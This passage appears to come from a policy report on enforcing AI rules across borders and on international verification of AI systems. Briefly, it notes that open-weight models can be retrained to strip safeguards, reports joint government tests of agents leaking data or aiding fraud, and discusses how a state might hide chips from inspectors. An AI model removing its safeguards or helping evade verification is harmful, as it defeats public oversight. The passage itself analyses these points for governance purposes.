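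Even if Italy managed to block DeepSeek's website, people in Italy who had the model's weights could still run it. They also wouldn't see the Italian warning, which appears only below the chat box in DeepSeek's own service. Anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards, and the original developer may never learn who has done this. Threatening the developer's profits also has little effect, because the developer gives the weights away.

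A government can still act against organisations that use the model. If the Spanish bank ran an open model on its own computers, its supervisor could inspect the bank as usual. Officials can also ask large hosting sites to remove the model before too many people have copied it. Removal would slow casual users but not a determined criminal.

Open weights also solve some problems. An auditor can study an open model's internals without asking permission, and METR didn't get that kind of access to OpenAI's main model. If a German company runs DeepSeek's model on a server in Frankfurt, the data needn't go to China, which removes the Berlin regulator's main objection. Open weights would probably make credit scoring easier to check. But publishing a model that could help somebody build a weapon is close to irreversible, so any compulsory check has to come before publication.

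### Does the rest of the world follow Brussels?

The EU hopes many companies will comply without threats. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt strict European rules worldwide. They do this when Europe is too big a market to give up and one version of a product is cheaper than two. Suppose following a European rule everywhere costs a company €30 million a year more than following it only in Europe. The company will apply the rule everywhere if maintaining a separate European version costs €50 million a year, but only in Europe if maintaining one costs €1 million.

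Companies responded to Europe's data protection law in opposite ways. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft said it would extend the law's main rights to customers around the world. Facebook rewrote its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which meant the law did not cover them.

Companies can usually vary their software by country easily. DeepSeek will show its Italian terms to people whose IP address is in Italy, which is the first national version of its site anywhere, according to the competition authority's decision. Meta has excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for some of its open models.

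A company can also withhold a product from Europe, as Apple has partly done with Siri AI, its new voice assistant. In June 2026 Apple announced that European iPhones and iPads would not get the assistant with that year's software. Macs in Europe do get it. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the biggest technology companies to open their products to rivals. The law classes Apple's phones and tablets as dominant products and entitles competing assistants to the same access to them as Siri.

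The two sides disagree about who is responsible. Apple says equal access would endanger privacy and security, and it offered to introduce within 18 months a safer way for rivals to connect. The Commission refused, and a spokesperson called the plan an excuse for delay, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*. In June, the Commission had denied that the law prevented a launch, as Marlene (2026) reported in *EU-Sprecher*.

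The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple hopes that frustrated customers will turn against the law. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that he expects the assistant to reach Europe at the end of March 2027 at the earliest. Apple's previous AI features arrived there about five months late.

The Siri case is weak evidence about safety rules, because the DMA concerns competition. But it shows that a very large company will sometimes give up part of a market for months to resist a law, which the simple model wouldn't predict. Apple can do this because it still sells the phones, so its V is only the extra profit from one feature, not its whole European business.

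The AI Act may have a stronger effect on models than the DMA has on features. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for Europe. If a provider tests its model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the Commission, the results apply to the copies Americans use too. But a company can easily limit anything it adds after training, such as a filter, a label or a complaints form, to Europe.

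### Tariffs after the Google fine

A company's own government can make it harder for foreign regulators to enforce a law against the company. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the DMA. The fine consisted of €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, criticised the decision the same day. His office said it created uncertainty for the previous year's trade deal, according to the headline of Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

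President Trump went further the next day. He said he would immediately open an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the United States considers unfair. He also predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* notes that a new investigation would take months and that Trump has carried out some tariff threats but retreated from others.

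This threat seems to have stalled. A Washington group launched an advertising campaign in October urging Trump to follow through, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan article that supports the idea. The group also wants federal agencies to review their contracts with European companies. The investigation had probably not begun by 28 November, when another partisan article, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still calling for its formal start. There is also no sign that the Commission has withdrawn the fine.

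The United States proposed new tariffs of up to 15% on the EU on 25 November, but for excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital rules. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the rate could rise to 20% if American officials find talks or existing commitments unsatisfactory. A dispute over technology could therefore affect the outcome. The State Department also warned the EU in November against a tax on large digital companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

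Even an unfulfilled tariff threat can influence a regulator, because the tariff could cost far more than the fine at issue. The EU sold the United States roughly €530 billion of goods in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of it would be about €5 billion a year, six times the Google fine. American importers would pay the tariff at first, but European car makers and farmers would lose sales and complain to their own governments about a dispute in which they have no part. In the model, the threat lowers p and b for American companies but not for Spanish or French ones, so European companies could end up following the law more strictly than their American competitors.

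The American complaint has some basis. According to Townhall, France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, described the money from another Google fine as "a new revenue stream" for the EU budget. If the quotation is fair, the remark was foolish, because it suggests that officials have a reason to fine foreign companies whether or not they deserve it. Still, the EU has also fined Chinese-owned TikTok heavily, as RedState concedes. The Commission could best answer the charge by publishing its evidence and pursuing European companies for the same violations. If it dropped good cases to avoid a tariff, large companies would learn to take their complaints to their president first.

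### Who else pays for a block?

Blocking a service punishes its users along with its owner. More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to X when Brazil blocked it in 2024, many of them journalists, small businesses and ordinary people with no part in the dispute. Anyone who got round the block with a VPN, a tool that disguises a user's location, risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Technically skilled users can usually get round a block, so it hurts other users most.

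Blocking systems also make mistakes. In October 2024, Italy's system for stopping illegal football streams cut off part of Google Drive for several hours, and people couldn't reach their files. The Italian privacy regulator wanted a similar power to block DeepSeek. Italy should be able to enforce its privacy law, but it would be wise to require a judge's approval and a quick way to correct errors.

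Private pressure can be worse, because nobody has to justify it in court. In July 2025 the games store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many legal ones, after payment companies objected to some of the games.

A democratic government might use pressure on app stores and threats to staff against an unsafe AI system. The greatest danger is that other governments can use the same methods against political opponents. In September 2021 Russia threatened to prosecute local employees of Apple and Google unless the companies removed a voting guide made by supporters of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader. Both companies removed it on the first day of a parliamentary election.

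Democracies shouldn't give up these methods just because authoritarian governments abuse them. But they should reserve blocking for serious harm and first try measures that disrupt users less, such as conditions on what banks and public bodies may buy. When they do block a service, they should set an end date and tell the company exactly what it must do to return. In Grok's case the harm came mainly from one image tool, and switching off only that tool would have spared people who used the chatbot for homework. Only xAI could do that, because internet providers can block a website's address but not a single function within it. The three governments therefore had to cut off the whole chatbot to get the company to act.

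## Could countries verify AI systems together?

A government acting alone can threaten a company's access to its market, but it can't inspect an office in another country unless that country agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had been testing American models before release, by agreement with the companies, until autumn 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was confident of getting access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about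 the permanence of any outcome".

Joint verification would make this access less dependent on one government's current preferences. The arrangements below are ordered from least to most demanding for a state.

| Arrangement | Who inspects? | Who is bound? | What happens to a state or company that stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Each country's own institute, usually with the company's consent | Nobody | It has no say in the methods |
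| A board that makes recommendations | National authorities, perhaps with joint tests | Nobody, legally | Other countries may criticise it |
| The Council of Europe's AI convention | Each state's own authorities | States that ratify it | Nothing |
| Mutual recognition of audits | An approved assessor in either country | States, which must accept each other's audits | Its companies pay for a second audit |
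| Certification of countries | National regulators inspect companies, and an international body checks the regulators | Member states and, through them, companies | Members refuse its AI products |
| An agency with its own inspectors | International staff | Member states and their companies | Members could refuse to sell it chips |

### Agreeing on how to test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members founded it in November 2024, and the UK is coordinating it in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. China is not a member, and the Network has no power over companies.

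The Network's members have run three joint tests. In the 2024 pilot, they tested a model on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network's name at the time). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

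UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest test, which was of AI agents. One group of countries gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Even in their best languages, the models passed only about 57% and 35% of the time. The best scores in an earlier exercise based on conversation were around 99%. The countries also used AI models to grade the agents, and these graders disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases, usually by being too lenient.

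Another group tested AI agents' hacking skills. The agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

These were small exercises, and the members anonymised the models because they mainly wanted to compare methods. But joint verification depends on those methods. If two governments can get different scores for the same model by using different graders, neither can rely on the other's result.

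In July 2026 the Network published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explains how to choose an existing test, get the best performance out of a model and check an automatic grader against human judgement. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. The guide is sensible, but it would have done little to help anyone foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

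The members also haven't agreed on how uniform test reports should be. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, isn't listed as a participant in the second or third test.

### A board and a treaty without inspectors

Canada wants a permanent body. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" board, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Its members compare their financial rules, review one another and make recommendations that no country has to follow.

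Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a stronger arrangement, a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would need access from the companies or from the states where they are based. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but didn't say whether it would definitely be set up. The plan is also harder than the comparison with finance suggests, because bank supervisors could already inspect banks when the Financial Stability Board began, while most countries have no AI supervisor with similar powers.

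The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council member states, to take effect.

States that ratify the treaty must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks in another suitable way. Even if the US company that scores the Spanish loan applicant came under the treaty, the applicant would still depend on which approach the US government had chosen. States needn't apply the treaty to national security. They must set up oversight at home and report to the other parties, but no international inspector can visit a company, so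 the treaty adds very little as a means of verification.

### Accepting another country's audit

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts a foreign audit as if one of its own assessors had done it. A developer that passed an audit in Singapore could sell in Canada without paying for another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists lower duplicate costs and easier access to foreign markets among the benefits for companies.

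Each country has to trust how the other approves its auditors. For ordinary products, two international networks, IAF and ILAC, make this possible by having accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* points out that the networks still have to extend this system to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of these arrangements as one indicator of a country's ability to cooperate on AI. However, an accreditation body can be good at checking laboratories without having any expertise in language models.

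The countries also have to agree on what needs an audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. A model could therefore need an audit in South Korea but not in a neighbouring country, which would then have no audit to offer in exchange.

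The EU's AI Act already allows mutual recognition. An assessor outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. This wouldn't help with the Spanish loan, because the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system.

The main danger is that companies will all go to the most lenient assessor whose certificates other countries accept. Europe had this problem with medical devices for years, because a manufacturer could hire an assessor, called a notified body, in any member state and its certificate was valid in all of them. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found assessors who seemed ready to approve it. Under the EU's newer rules, manufacturers must tell an assessor if another has refused them. AI companies should have to disclose refusals too, and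 the importing country should choose some foreign audits to repeat, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

Even an honest foreign approval can be wrong. Regulators around the world relied heavily on American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the work to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Europe's regulator then reviewed the plane itself before letting it fly there again. A country that recognises foreign AI audits should keep the right to review the systems itself and to see the auditor's files.

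### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. National regulators would license the largest models, the companies that train them and big data centres. The paper's example thresholds were 10²⁴ calculations for training a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Far more projects would exceed those thresholds today.

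The organisation itself couldn't punish anyone. Member states would refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Suppose a country's AI companies make €2 billion a year in profit abroad, and supervising them properly would cost €300 million. The incentive works like this:

1. Without an agreement, the country saves €300 million by leaving its companies alone, and other countries bear part of the risk. This is free riding.
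2. Some countries form the organisation and shut out uncertified products. If they account for 10% of the foreign profit, the country loses €200 million, so it still gains by staying out.
3. More countries join. Once members account for half of the profit, staying out costs €1 billion, and the country agrees to supervise its companies.
4. As a member, it has to shut out uncertified products too, so the next country faces an even larger closed market.

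Governments often fail to punish rule-breakers because each hopes another will take on the burden. The strongest version of Trager and colleagues' proposal addresses this by making the import ban a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, which would give each member a reason to enforce the ban.

The incentive fails if a major supplier stays out. Without the United States, members would have to give up ChatGPT and Claude, and few governments would do that. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, they could set off a chain of exits. The ban on goods made with AI has also become less workable since 2023, because so many programmers now use AI to write code that the ban could cover nearly anything containing a computer.

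### Evidence from airlines and banks

The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits whether governments enforce them. ICAO can't ground a plane, but countries can restrict airlines whose home governments fall short of the standards. The United States also independently checks foreign regulators against ICAO's standards.

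Thailand's experience suggests that the pressure works. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious weaknesses in how the country supervised its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, although the United States didn't restore the top rating until 2025. The United States also downgraded Mexico from 2021 to 2023, which kept Mexican airlines from adding American routes, and Mexico changed its aviation law to recover its rating.

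A country that lacks expertise can get help from others. Trager and colleagues write that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there until ICAO considered the concern resolved.

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) credits ICAO with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. That is plausible, but planes and navigation also improved, so the countries that lost access and then fixed their regulators are better evidence. Rules are easier to enforce in aviation than in AI because a plane has to land somewhere and officials can turn it away.

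The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fights money laundering in a similar way. Its members evaluate one another's laws and how well they work in practice, and the FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Earlier research on banking found no clear effect. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing.

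In 2022, however, FATF reported that about three-quarters of countries had adequate laws but that many were doing too little to enforce them. It has also never grey-listed the United States, even though its evaluators found in 2016 that the country had serious failings in how it identified companies' real owners. An international AI verification body would probably be just as lenient with powerful members.

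Still, a treaty backed by trade pressure looks better than one without it. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found most treaties hadn't achieved their aims, and those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance did best.

### An agency with its own inspectors

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for UN members to explore a new institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models reached dangerous levels of ability (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed the statement, including those of Germany, Spain, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The statement doesn't create an agency or define the dangerous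 levels of ability.

About 400 scientists proposed a narrower body in October. It would set standards for containing dangerous models and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A register would be easier to agree on than inspections, and Australia could have used it to learn about the Medicare breach, provided that OpenAI had to report the breach.

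*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several degrees of monitoring. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an international body could check their rules and enforcement. People who want inspectors usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear sites and account for the material there.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the IAEA depends on the consent of states and can't enforce its findings alone. The agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty that bans most countries from having nuclear weapons, and both built them.

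*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would go further than the IAEA. A joint technical body would monitor AI chips and research, and inspectors would make "challenge inspections" of sites that a member finds suspicious. The United States and China would also each verify compliance independently, because neither would trust the joint body alone.

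### Checking a rival that may cheat

Verification between rival countries has to work even if a government helps its own companies cheat. Inspectors would need a full list of advanced chips, a way to tell what those chips are doing, and a way to find any that are missing from the list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another. Three are technical: security features inside the chips and two kinds of monitoring device separate from the chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Intelligence gathering can work without the other side's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations this way.

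Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1% of them for a banned training run. If inspectors examine 300 at random, and an examination always reveals what a chip has been doing, the chance of missing the violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they examined 50, it would be about 60%. But if the country used 1,000 chips hidden in an undeclared building for the run, inspectors could examine all 100,000 declared chips and still miss it.

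There is no reliable way to examine these systems yet, either. Each chip would have to keep a record that its owner couldn't falsify, even though the owner has the hardware and can take it apart. The owner would also suspect a monitoring device built by a rival of stealing secrets. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, which is meant to handle this sort of cheating.

Methods that rely on people could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates incident reporting, whistleblower programmes and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers might need asylum, and the interviews should take place somewhere neutral. The feasibility rating looks politically optimistic, since it is hard to imagine either government letting its best AI engineers talk privately to the other's inspectors.

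### What Brussels, Washington and Beijing want

The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk reports that the EU renewed the effort after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, hoping that a weaker President Trump would be easier to persuade. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

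Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he has been more open to a deal with China alone. After meeting President Xi Jinping there, he announced some "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026).

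China supports coordination on safety. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms. But no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab, as the analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Allowing in a foreign inspector would be a much bigger step.

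The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since Xi Jinping met President Biden in California in 2023. A meeting in Switzerland the following year went badly. Chinese officials treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

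The United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

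None of these agreements provides for inspection. A country could break the promise about military decisions without any change visible to a satellite or a visitor, since the same weapon might work with or without a human approving each strike.

The incident channel is more practical. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The governments would probably need technical staff to run the channel. According to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the White House's AI task force said in October that American developers must report security incidents. Both governments would also have to set a reporting deadline so that companies couldn't delay as OpenAI did over the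 Medicare breach.

### Would inspectors steal secrets?

Both governments have reason to worry about espionage. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Trager and colleagues write that some states are also believed to have used the IAEA to learn technical secrets.

Each country could inspect its own companies while an international body checks the national regulators. This would protect most trade secrets and should work between friendly countries. Between rivals, each side would have to trust the other's government, which is what they wanted to avoid. Some tests reveal less than others. A fairness test of a loan-scoring system gives away little, but a test of a frontier model's hacking skills could expose what a rival wants to know.

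Even talks between governments can look like a way to gather intelligence. Chow reports that former US officials favour them partly because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing an equally good reason to refuse. Trump has the same concern about what the US would reveal. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said of America's lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

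### Would poorer countries have a say?

Most of these plans would start with a few rich countries. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established, with the G7, where leaders met technology executives while everyone else looked on. Countries that had no part in writing the standards could still lose trade for failing them, as some countries on FATF's lists have.

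Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor companies on behalf of countries that can't afford their own AI regulator. They would also give countries without a frontier AI industry seats on its board. Both ideas would help, though free inspections would do little for a country whose companies only use American or Chinese models. That country needs access to test results for the models its people use, in the languages they speak.

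The Network's third test shows how wider membership can improve testing. Kenya contributed new tasks and checked results in Kiswahili, and the members found that safeguards didn't always work equally well across languages. An English-only test could miss a failure that affected millions of Kenyans. But Kenya is still the Network's only African member.

### Can it happen fast enough?

Governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944, but it didn't begin compulsory safety audits of its members until 1999. Leading AI companies now release new models every few months. If an agency took even five years to negotiate, it would start with rules for systems no longer in use.

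Trager and colleagues want countries to settle the structure within six months of a summit and leave the detailed standards until later. They would also let a small group of countries start without the rest. This group could move faster, but it would have little power over developers in countries that stayed out.

Countries could take some steps without a new agency. At the UN Security Council in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Britain plans to make a single set of global standards the main focus of its G20 presidency, LBC reports. The Network already has people who could write the technical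 parts. Countries should be able to agree on a definition and a reporting deadline within months, without letting foreign inspectors into their laboratories.
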